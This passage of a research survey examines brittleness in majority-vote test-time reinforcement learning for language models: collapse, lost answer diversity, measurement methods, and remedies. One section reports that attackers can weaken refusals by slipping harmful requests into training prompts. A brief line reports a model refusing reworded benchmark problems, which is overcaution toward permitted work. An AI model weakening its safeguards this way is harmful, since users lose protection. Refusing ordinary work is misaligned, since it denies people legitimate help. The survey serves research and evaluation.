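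The loss of variety also removes a protection within training. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect, in which most rewards can be correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, but two of eight samples answer 12 and the other six give six different wrong answers. The two 12s win the vote and are wrongly rewarded, but the other six samples correctly get 0, so six of the eight rewards are right. If seven samples answer 12 and the eighth gives a different wrong answer, only one reward is right.

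Asking the model to check its own work may not help either. *TRUER* warns that such a check can share the errors that produced the wrong majority. A separate verifier has the same weakness if its training data come from majority answers.

### Questions with several valid answers

Training on majority votes can suppress correct answers when a question has more than one. Suppose a model is asked for two whole numbers whose product is 36, and eight samples give 6 × 6 four times, 4 × 9 three times and 3 × 12 once. All eight are correct, but the majority vote gives each 6 × 6 an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1.

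Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, measured this effect on three kinds of puzzle: finding cause-and-effect relationships, reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and finding logical expressions that fit the evidence. They counted the share of each puzzle's valid answers that a model found in 16 to 27 samples. Their comparison method used an answer key and gave extra reward to rare correct answers. The average shares found after training were:

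| Puzzle | Qwen3-1.7B, majority vote | Qwen3-1.7B, answer key | Qwen3-8B, majority vote | Qwen3-8B, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 36.9% | 51.2% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 9.1% | 27.8% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| Logical expressions | 31.0% | 46.2% | 26.0% | 46.5% |

In the first two rows, both models get the same score under voting, with no variation across five random seeds, as expected if every model ended up with exactly one valid answer per puzzle. Accuracy under voting was close to perfect in several of the structure experiments, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the loss. The larger model also fell further short of what it could achieve with the answer key. Part of that gap comes from the extra reward for rare answers, because the comparison does not include training with the answer key alone.

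*MS-TTRL* proposes a label-free remedy in which the model checks each distinct answer and gets a larger reward for rare answers that pass. On MACE-Math, a set of mathematics problems with several solutions each, Qwen3-1.7B found 44.3% of the solutions after training this way, compared with 34.4% after training with voting. It had found more than 44.3% before either kind of training.

### Harmful requests and mixed questions

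In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on both mathematics problems and harmful requests. They used majority voting to train five instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on AMC problems, either alone or with other prompts added. Each mixed run added 60% as many prompts as there were AMC problems, taken from one of three collections of harmful requests or from a collection of ordinary instructions.

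Training on mathematics alone mostly left the models' compliance with harmful requests unchanged. The mixed runs had lower accuracy on AMC, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With harmful requests | With ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 to 13.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3 to 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2 to 6.1 | 6.2 |
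| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 to 21.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 to 9.0 | 9.5 |

When harmful requests were added to the training questions, the Qwen models still improved on AMC, but the Llama models ended below their starting accuracy in eight of nine runs. The 1-billion-parameter Llama often called a problem "classic" and gave 0 as the answer. Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper gives the result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained only on mathematics as 14.0% in one place and 11.0% in another.

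Mixing in harmful requests usually made the models refuse more. Compliance fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour is already dominant. That does not fit Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose compliance with one collection fell from 74% to zero. The paper also notes that the program voted on the last token of responses without a numerical answer, which may explain this case. Refusals tend to end in the same words, while compliant responses end in many different ways. If 16 of 64 responses were refusals with the same last token and the other 48 all ended differently, the refusals would win the vote.

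Ordinary instructions had the opposite effect, raising compliance with held-out harmful requests in all five models by 2 to 16 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's compliance rose from 4% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following harmless instructions made them more willing to follow harmful ones. This result is more worrying for a live service because it can happen without an attacker.

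Deliberate manipulation can do more damage. When researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts that combined a harmful request with a math problem, its compliance with held-out harmful requests rose from about 1% to 45%, and its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. The rise in compliance was smaller and temporary with a different set of requests. A filter that gave a reward only when the majority answer was a number worked against plain harmful requests in one test but failed against the combined prompts.

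Other ways of updating a model in use can also weaken its refusals. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) trained several open models on the text of a user's prompt, without votes or harmful data. The average rate at which attacks succeeded within ten attempts rose from 4% to 17%. Khattar and colleagues saw little such change when they trained only on mathematics, so the effect probably depends on the training text and the method. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies a setting closer to a chat service, in which updates from earlier questions persist into later turns of the conversation. An attacker in this setting can influence the training just by choosing what to ask.

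### A decline without an answer key

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of majority-vote pseudo-labels kept falling before the model's performance dropped sharply. Training became stable when the researchers left out the wrong labels, which is good evidence that those labels caused the collapse. But the researchers needed the answer key to find them. Without it, an operator would have seen agreement among the model's answers rising, which also happens when a model improves. Researchers have proposed warning signs that don't require an answer key, but have tested them mainly on benchmarks.

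An average score on known problems can miss changes that matter to individual users. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became more accurate overall on MATH-500 after training, but it no longer solved about a tenth of the problems that its original majority vote had answered correctly. Someone who had checked the system on those problems before training would have had no reason to expect the new errors.

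How often such failures would occur in a live system is unknown. The studies described here used benchmark questions and simulated streams or conversations, and none reports on a released product that trains on its users' unlabeled questions. They therefore do not estimate how many real questions a model could train on before its performance declined, or how long the decline would go unnoticed.

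## How is brittleness measured?

No single score separates a robust model from a brittle one. Pass@1 can rise while a model stops producing correct answers to hard problems. Measures that need no answer key, such as agreement among samples, can look the same whether a model is improving or collapsing. The most informative tests use known answers, many samples per problem, and altered or unfamiliar problems. Even in these tests, small test sets, formatting and memorised problems can shift scores by as much as the effects being studied.

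### Estimating pass@k

The formula for pass@k given earlier uses a model's true chance of solving a problem, which nobody knows. Suppose a researcher draws *n* samples and *c* of them are correct. Putting *c*/*n* in place of the true chance gives an estimate that is too low on average. OpenAI researchers introduced the standard correction in 2021, for testing models that write code. It is the share of all possible selections of *k* samples from the *n* that include at least one correct sample:

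$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 32 samples are correct and *k* is 16, a random set of 16 samples excludes the first correct one with probability 16/32 and, given that, excludes the second with probability 15/31. The probability of excluding both is 0.24, so pass@16 is 0.76. Using 2/32 as the success rate *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^16 gives 0.64.

The estimate for a single problem is still rough. With one correct sample instead of two, it would be 0.50, and with three it would be 0.89. Averaging over many problems or drawing more than *k* samples reduces this variation. With exactly 16 samples, each problem's estimate of pass@16 is either 0 or 1.

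Pass@k can fall while pass@1 is still rising, as it did in many of the majority-vote runs described earlier, so it can reveal damage that an ordinary accuracy test misses. However, pass@k does not show that the reasoning was valid. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a flawed chain can reach the right answer by coincidence, and more attempts make this more likely. Rahman and colleagues' faithful diversity partly avoids this problem by counting only chains that support their answers.

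### Majority accuracy as a baseline

A pass@1 above the model's original majority accuracy shows that training did more than sharpen its answers. He et al. compared the two on AIME 2024, using 1,024 samples per problem for the original vote. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a majority accuracy of 37.3% before training and a pass@1 of 48.9% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%.

He and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to solve problems. The scores are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because the models had trained on the same 30 problems for 100 passes. The 68.1% is also far above the 40.2% that Zuo and colleagues reported for the same model, method and exam, and He and colleagues do not explain the difference.

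Majority accuracy is less useful as a warning, because it does not register the loss of correct minority answers.

### Which problems changed

Results by difficulty level show whether gains on easy problems hide losses on hard ones. Researchers often sort problems by the starting model's measured solve rate, which can create false gains. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all of its first eight attempts 43% of the time. If researchers label such problems "unsolved" and test again after training, some will seem newly solved even if the model has not changed. Researchers can remove this bias by using one set of samples to sort the problems and another to measure the starting accuracy.

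Counts of problems gained and lost need similar care. Lin and colleagues count losses more readily than gains, and their categories overlap. For example, a problem that goes from 90% correct to 65% is both "degraded" and "stable always right". A fairer count would use the same cut-off in both directions, such as a change of 20 percentage points. Researchers would also need to sample the unchanged model twice, as Wilson and colleagues did, to see how many problems cross the cut-off by chance.

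Tests in other subjects show how far the effects spread. *Co-rewarding* trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH and tested it more widely. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Test | Before training | Majority vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.8 | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 23.4 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50.9 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
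| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 52.9 | 56.9 | 57.1 |

Outside mathematics, voting did about as well as the answer key, so these scores show no sign of brittleness, but none of them measures performance under repeated sampling. The GSM8K result looks odd, because a model that solves 72% of competition problems should solve more than 28% of easier school problems. Most of the 62-point gain on GSM8K probably came from the model learning to write answers in a form that the grading program could read.

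### Altered problems

A model that has learned a method should still be able to use it when a problem's names, numbers or wording change. When *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered MATH problems, most models lost a little accuracy on simple alterations, which the original method still solves, and much more on hard ones. Part of the larger loss is expected because the hard versions are more difficult. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 problems to make them harder and measured the drop rate, which is the share of the original accuracy that was lost. A fall from 60% to 45%, for example, is a drop rate of 25%.

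*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Accuracy fell by up to 54% on average for models with openly available parameters, while most leading commercial models lost little accuracy. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused many of the altered prompts. Refusals lower the score without showing that the model would have reasoned badly, so they should be counted separately.

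The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on predicting when reasoning will fail, uses a wider range of changes. It rewords problems, renames variables, moves the same mathematics to a new setting, adds typing errors or irrelevant details, and creates versions with no solution.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, give the competition's definition of a robust answer. It covers only problems that a model always solves in their original form. If $a_0$ is the accuracy on the original and $a_\phi$ the accuracy on alteration φ, the largest drop is

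$$\Delta=\max_\phi\,(a_0-a_\phi)$$

An answer counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and as "spurious" if Δ is at least 0.25. Because Δ is the largest of seven drops, the test is sensitive to chance. For example, if a model solves every altered version 95% of the time and the testers draw eight samples of each, at least one version will show a drop of 0.25 or more about a third of the time.

Measured brittleness also depends on how the problems are altered. In a small set of olympiad problems, Ishraq and colleagues found that versions with no solution most often determined the label, while changes to the surface text rarely did. A test that only reworded problems would also have missed a failure they found in Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. When given competition problems containing a contradiction, the model pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 samples and gave the original problem's answer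 in 44% of them.

These studies tested finished models rather than comparing the same model before and after label-free training. In that comparison, the drop in accuracy from original to altered problems can mislead on its own. For example, training could raise accuracy from 60% to 75% on the original problems and from 52% to 60% on the altered ones. The drop would grow from 8 points to 15, even though the model improved on both sets and about half of the gain carried over to the altered problems. The gain would be brittle if accuracy on the altered problems stayed at 52% or fell.

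### Signals that need no answer key

Without reference answers, a developer can still record how a model's outputs change. Four common signals have the following patterns:

| Signal | Usual change during collapse | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Falls, but can rise if the text becomes incoherent | It also falls while accuracy is rising |
| Response length | Shrinks or grows, depending on the reward and the model | It can shrink because repetition disappears |
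| Agreement among samples | Rises towards 100% | It also rises as a model improves |
| Distance from the starting model | Jumps as accuracy falls | Useful training also moves the model |

High entropy does not guarantee better reasoning. When He and colleagues trained with self-certainty at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, entropy stayed high but accuracy was lower. Training for varied solutions can also lower accuracy, even with an answer key. In Li and colleagues' work on adaptive replay, one such method, R1-Zero-Div, lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's average pass@1 from 20.9% to 5.3% and its pass@8 from 44.2% to 18.9%.

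Li and colleagues also score variety directly, by counting distinct equations, comparing word sequences and measuring how similar the responses are in meaning. These scores can detect narrowing that entropy misses, but responses with unrelated errors also score as varied. The scores are most informative when researchers apply them only to correct responses, which requires an answer key.

Agreement alone is an ambiguous measure because, in He and colleagues' runs on 32 problems, it rose both when accuracy on those problems stayed high and when almost every pseudo-label was wrong. Counting distinct answers across problems helps identify one kind of collapse, but it would not have detected the failure of Ding's small network.

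The distance between a trained model and its starting model, usually measured as KL divergence, depends on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that reinforcement learning changed Qwen's token probabilities much less on MATH-500, parts of which the model had memorised, than on newly generated arithmetic. A small distance on familiar problems therefore does not show that the model has changed little on others.

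Ishraq and colleagues tried to predict robustness from a model's internal activations. Their predictor estimates how long another model would spend on a problem and treats easier problems as more robust. It was right in 28 of 34 cases from the competition's labelled set. On MATH problems, however, the relation reversed, and the chance that a robust case ranked above a spurious one fell from 0.88 to 0.35, where random guessing would give 0.5.

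### Flip rate

Lin and colleagues propose *flip rate* as an early warning for test-time training. At each step they take a majority vote on every problem in the batch, and the flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous vote. For a single problem *i*, they average over the last *W* votes:

$$\text{FR}_i=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_i^{\,s}\neq\hat a_i^{\,s-1}\big]$$

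Here $\hat a_i^{\,s}$ is the majority answer in vote *s*, and the bracketed term is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. They set *W* to 5 and treat a rate above 0.3 as a sign of competition between answers. If the majority answers in six successive votes are 12, 15, 12, 12, 12 and 12, the first two of the five comparisons are changes, so the flip rate is 0.4. If the next two majority answers are also 12, the rate falls to zero.

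In experiments with three models and four mathematics tests, the flip rate rose while answers were competing and fell once one answer became dominant. It fell before pass@1 visibly declined. Answers competed for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and for a shorter period on the AIME exams.

A low flip rate shows that the vote has settled, but not whether the answer is right. To separate harmless from dangerous settling, Lin and colleagues also record whether a problem's flip rate was ever high. This record identifies problems that were once contested, including those where the right answer eventually won.

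Chance also produces flips. If an unchanged model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, two successive votes of 64 samples each will disagree about a third of the time, which is above the threshold of 0.3.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is unreliable when a model solves almost none or almost all of the problems. They find it most useful when initial pass@1 is between about 30% and 70%, and advise retuning the settings for each dataset. A developer without labels cannot directly check whether a model's initial pass@1 is in that range.

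The evidence that the flip rate drives accuracy is weaker than the evidence on timing. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five versions of the training had very different flip rates but ended with nearly the same pass@1. On AMC, for example, the best version reached 53.8% and ordinary majority voting reached 52.4%.

The measure also requires repeated votes on the same problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline on DAPO before it had seen any training problem twice, so its training votes would have given no flip rate by then. A developer could instead ask the model the same unlabelled questions at regular intervals, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

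### Model Collapse Step

He et al. designed *Model Collapse Step* for a different purpose, to predict which starting model will gain most from ground-truth training. They train each candidate with majority voting until it collapses, and treat a later collapse as a sign of a better candidate.

They define the collapse step as the first step at which *reward accuracy* falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key. In the earlier example, eight samples gave the answers 12 (five times), 15 (twice) and 9 (once). If 12 is right, all eight rewards match and reward accuracy is 100%. If 15 is right, only the sample that answered 9 gets the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. If none is right, the three samples outside the majority correctly get 0, and reward accuracy is 37.5%.

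He and colleagues describe the method as needing no ground-truth labels. Training needs none, but measuring reward accuracy does, because their formula compares each reward with the one from the answer key. They report no test of a label-free substitute, such as the point at which the model gives the same answer to most problems.

A threshold of 1% also detects collapse very late. Reward accuracy gets that low only when nearly every sample agrees with a wrong majority, and ordinary accuracy has already fallen by then. A collapsed model may never cross the threshold at all. If it answers 1 to every problem and 1 is correct for 2% of them, reward accuracy stays at 2%.

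He et al. tested the measure on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they compared the collapse step with the improvement on AIME 2024 after one training pass through DAPO with ground-truth rewards. Models that collapsed later improved more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between a model's pass@256 and pass@1 did. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable when they changed the training settings.

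To make the test cheaper, they chose settings that speed up collapse. The seven models then collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, or 662 steps in total. The reported saving comes from this comparison, which assumes 7,000 tokens per response and eight responses per problem:

| Test of all seven models | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth training | 7,000 × 8 × 17,000 problems × 7 models | 6.66 billion |
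| Model Collapse Step | 7,000 × 8 × 662 steps × 32 problems | 1.19 billion |

The ratio is 5.6 with 32 problems per step and would be 2.8 with the paper's default of 64. The saving is smallest for the best candidates because they take longest to collapse. At 32 problems per step, it is about 38-fold for the model that collapsed after 14 steps and 2.7-fold for the one that lasted 195.

The sample has only seven models, and their collapse steps form two groups, one below 25 and the other above 110. A strong correlation could come mainly from the difference between the groups, so the result does not establish that the measure can rank similar models. A late collapse also does not show that a model was robust before then, since pass@k can fall long before reward accuracy reaches 1%.

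### Small exams and single runs

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that pass@1 on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, varied by up to 15 points across seeds. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but with one independent sample per problem, a standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points. The figure is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs.

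Drawing 32 samples per problem reduces this sampling noise to at most 1.6 points, but the exam still has only 30 questions, which may happen to suit one model better than another. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that scores varied widely between AIME exams from different years, with most models doing much worse on those from 1994 and 2025. A lower score on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 therefore does not prove that a model had memorised the 2024 exam.

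Results also vary between training runs. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an OLMo-2 model on arithmetic with random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of only 4.5 points, but the best run reached 80%. A paper that reported only the best run would have shown a 66.5-point gain from rewards that contained no information.

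### Better formatting

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that programs that extract answers by matching text patterns often mark correct answers wrong, and that how often they do so depends on the model's family and size. Smaller Llama 3 models had particular trouble following the required format on some tasks. When training fixes the format, the higher score can look like better reasoning, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

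Understating a model's score before training exaggerates any later gain. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Chandak and colleagues re-examined in 2025 seven papers that had reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning, and found that the papers had substantially understated the original models' scores.

Using a newer test does not separate gains in formatting from gains in reasoning. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded a model only for the format and length of its answers, and accuracy rose even on tests released after the model. To separate the two, researchers can report the share of unreadable answers and add a control run that rewards readable answers whether or not they are correct.

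### Problems the model has already seen

Test problems that appear in a model's pretraining data are called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* applied the completion test described earlier to several sets of problems. The share that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed word for word was:

| Test | Given the first 60% | Given the first 80% |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 55.4% |
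| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 5.0% |

The last two tests were released after the model, so their rates show how often it can guess the ending of a problem. The rates for the older tests are much higher. When given only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a different contamination score and reports 45.9% for Qwen3-4B on MATH and 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 14.8% for an older model, Pythia-1.4B. Whether Llama is an uncontaminated comparison therefore depends on the version and the test. The same contamination score was zero for every model on a variant of GSM8K that keeps the original wording but redefines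 the arithmetic operators.

Contamination does not explain every gain from uninformative rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random rewards did not reliably improve Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, while Mao and colleagues saw large gains in some runs on synthetic problems. These results are compatible if most such runs gain little and a few gain a lot.

Memorised test problems can also make a model look more brittle than it is. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) points out that further training can overwrite memorised answers, so a lower test score may reflect forgotten answers instead of weaker reasoning. Its experiments used very small models, with up to 344 million parameters. Checking whether scores also fall on new problems would help to tell the two apart.

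Whether an exam is new to a model depends on when the model was released. AIME 2025 is new to Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024, but may not be new to Qwen3, which came out after the exam. A new exam can also contain familiar kinds of problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model that has seen 10,000 similar questions may solve the next one by following a pattern.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

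Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Reporting only the checkpoint with the highest score hides any later collapse, and choosing it requires an answer key that a developer training without labels would not have. Luck also inflates the highest score. If 20 checkpoints are equally accurate and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average.

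Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of labelled problems avoids inflating the score. Also reporting the final checkpoint's score shows how well the model would have done without labels to choose a checkpoint.

### A minimal test plan

The following plan would separate a robust model from a brittle one at moderate cost:

1. Train the same starting model with the label-free reward, with an answer key, and with a reward for readable answers only. Use the same problems and number of steps, and at least three random seeds for each. Repeat the comparison with a model from outside the Qwen family.
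2. Prepare about 300 problems similar to the training set but not in it, and an altered version of each that keeps the mathematics the same. Add a set of harder problems published after the starting model, a set from another subject, and some problems with no solution.
3. Draw 64 samples per problem before training, at fixed intervals and at the end. Choose the steps in advance, and continue well past the point where accuracy first levels off.
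4. Report pass@1, pass@16, majority accuracy and the share of unreadable answers for each set. Count problems gained and lost with equal cut-offs, and compare the counts with two rounds of sampling from the unchanged model.
5. Record entropy, length, agreement and flip rate on a fixed set of questions, then use the answer key to check whether any of them gave a warning before accuracy fell.

A test with more problems can detect smaller changes in success rate. If the change has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across problems, the 95% margin of error on the average change is about 3.4 points with 300 problems and 11 points with 30.

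A robust model would keep most of its gain on the altered and harder problems, and its pass@16 would not fall. A brittle one would do better on the original problems but improve little or get worse on the others. If the model trained with an answer key shows the same losses, the cause is probably reinforcement learning in general rather than the missing labels.

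## Which changes to the training reduce the brittleness?

Different changes reduce collapse and the loss of variety. Blocking updates to the tokens of the final answer kept several models from collapsing, but some of them still found fewer correct answers under repeated sampling after test-time training. Rewarding varied solutions raised pass@16 above the starting model's in 29 of 30 comparisons, though one of those runs lasted only 180 steps. Formal proofs can catch wrong votes, but the reward then no longer comes only from the model's outputs. Each change also tests an explanation from an earlier section, because removing a real cause should reduce the damage.

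### Rewarding varied solutions

Because majority voting rewards all routes to the popular answer equally, Zhou and colleagues designed EVOL-RL to pay more for unusual ones. A sample without a readable numerical answer gets −1, and the others get

$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the sample gives the majority answer}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it gives another answer}\end{cases}$$

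where $\tilde u_i$ is a novelty score between 0 and 1. To compute it, a separate embedding model turns each chain of thought into a vector, so that similar texts get similar vectors. The raw score is $u_i = 1-(\bar s_i+m_i)/2$. Here $\bar s_i$ is the sample's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to its closest match on either side. The method then rescales the scores on each side to run from 0 to 1. The two reward bands do not overlap, so the most repetitive majority sample still earns more than the most original dissenter.

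In the earlier example of eight samples, five answered 12 and three gave other answers. If the novelty scores on each side are evenly spaced, the advantages are:

| Samples | Majority vote | EVOL-RL, least to most novel |
|---|---|---|
| Five that answer 12 | +0.77 each | +0.42 to +1.08 |
| Three that do not | −1.29 each | −1.58 to −0.92 |

The penalties for the three dissenters total −3.75, close to the −3.87 under voting. EVOL-RL therefore protects unusual solutions that reach the popular answer much more than unpopular answers. Its effect is larger when all eight samples agree, because voting then provides no signal, but EVOL-RL's rewards still range from 0.5 to 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of about −1.5 to +1.5. The update makes the most typical solution less likely and the most unusual one more likely.

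The method also uses an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from becoming too certain of each token. Its asymmetric clipping sets a looser limit on upward changes, so rare, highly rewarded samples can gain more probability in one update.

Zhou and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about the objective

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r(y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d(y,y')]$$

where *d* measures how different two sampled solutions are. If λ is positive but below $1/(2D_{\max})$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference, the best model gives only correct solutions and uses every correct method at least sometimes. Without the second term, a model with one correct method scores just as well. The theorem assumes that the reward *r* identifies correct solutions. With a majority vote in its place, the same reasoning would favour many routes to the majority answer, even a wrong one.

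EVOL-RL beat majority voting by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 in pass@16, across two Qwen3 models, three training sets and five tests. Compared with the starting model, majority voting lowered pass@16 in 24 of the 30 combinations. EVOL-RL lowered it in one, from 39.4% to 38.1%, when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on AIME 2024 and tested on the same exam.

Under EVOL-RL, majority accuracy on AIME 2025 also kept rising after it had levelled off under voting. Among MATH-500 problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct sample rose from 45.3% to 55.5% between steps 40 and 105, while it fell under voting. But by step 105 the EVOL-RL model was writing 1,983 tokens per response, compared with 488 under voting, so part of the gain could come from longer reasoning rather than more varied reasoning.

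The ablations, which remove one part at a time, do not settle which part matters most. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025, which was in neither training set (pass@1 / pass@16, in percent):

| Version | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full EVOL-RL | 16.1 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| Without the novelty score | 11.1 / 34.8 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 14.7 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
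| Without asymmetric clipping | 11.4 / 31.3 | 8.1 / 31.1 |
| Majority vote | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that novelty matters most after training on MATH-500. That holds for pass@16 on AIME 2024, which fell from 43.2% to 27.0% without it, but on AIME 2025 removing either of the other parts lowered pass@16 slightly more. When the model was trained on AIME 2024 without the entropy bonus, its scores on all five tests stayed within about two points of the untrained model's, so it seems to have learned almost nothing instead of collapsing. The experiments show that encouraging variety helps, but they give less support to the claim that lost solution methods caused the damage.

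### Trusting close votes less

Majority voting gives full credit to the leading answer even when its lead is narrow. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, use every distinct answer as a pseudo-label in turn and add up the resulting losses. An answer given by a share $f_j$ of the samples gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-(1-f_j)^2/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad \sigma=0.5$$

For the split of five, two and one, the weights are 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. The combined advantages are +0.24 for each answer of 12, −0.38 for each 15 and −0.46 for the 9. The update still favours the majority answer but has only about a third of its usual strength. With a split of seven to one, it has nearly two-thirds.

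If no answer to a problem gets at least three of 16 votes, RESTRAIN gives every sample an advantage of −1, which makes the model less likely to repeat any of them. This rule applies where the model's answers agree least, although the abstract describes the method as penalising overconfident samples. RESTRAIN also gives each problem a fixed weight, which is lower if the starting model's answers to it disagreed.

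Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | RESTRAIN | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 19.2 | 30.6 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.9 | 40.5 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.5 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 | 19.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 |

The first two rows average six tests and the others five. The near-tie in the first row depends on a set of multiple-choice science questions, on which the model trained with RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and the model trained with the answer key scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics tests, the RESTRAIN model averaged 46.1% and the answer-key model 49.0%. Removing RESTRAIN's fixed problem weights lowered the science score by 17 points but left the mathematics average unchanged, so the science score may partly reflect something other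 than reasoning, such as answer format.

Other methods sometimes scored slightly higher than RESTRAIN. OctoThinker scored 27.6% on Minerva's quantitative problems when trained on pseudo-labels chosen once, before training, by a vote among the starting model's answers, and 26.1% when trained with RESTRAIN. In test-time training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ETMR scored 0.2 points higher than RESTRAIN on AIME 2024, but RESTRAIN scored 4.1 points higher on average.

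In the most informative ablation, Yu and colleagues varied how the problem weights were set. The model collapsed at around 100 steps when the weights were recalculated during training, but kept improving when they were calculated once from the starting model. This supports the view that collapse comes from a feedback loop in which the changing model keeps altering its own training signal.

The method depends on precise settings. Moving the threshold from three votes to two or five lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 51.0% to about 43%, close to the score for plain voting, and doubling the penalty lowered it to 39.1%. The same settings worked on several models, but finding them took tests with known answers. One entry in the ablations also looks like a mistake, because the paper gives identical scores on all six tests for a threshold of eight votes and for removing the soft pseudo-labels.

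### Protecting answers that are losing the vote

Lin and colleagues base TTRL-Guard on each problem's flip rate, which is how often its majority answer has changed recently. While the flip rate is high, the method scales down both the problem's rewards and its share of the loss. Scaling the rewards alone would have no effect, because GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. The method also sets aside up to 30% of the problem's share of the loss to reward minority answers that appear in at least a quarter of the samples. Once a contested problem settles on one answer, the method skips its updates 70% of the time, in case that answer is wrong.

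The quarter-of-samples rule would almost always exclude an answer that appears in 5% of samples, and on hard problems the correct answer is often that rare.

Lin and colleagues compared the method with two rivals. SCOPE uses the model's confidence at each step to weight the reward, and CoVerRL trains the model to verify answers as well as produce them. Average pass@1 on four mathematics tests, in percent, was:

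| Model | Majority vote | SCOPE | CoVerRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.7 |

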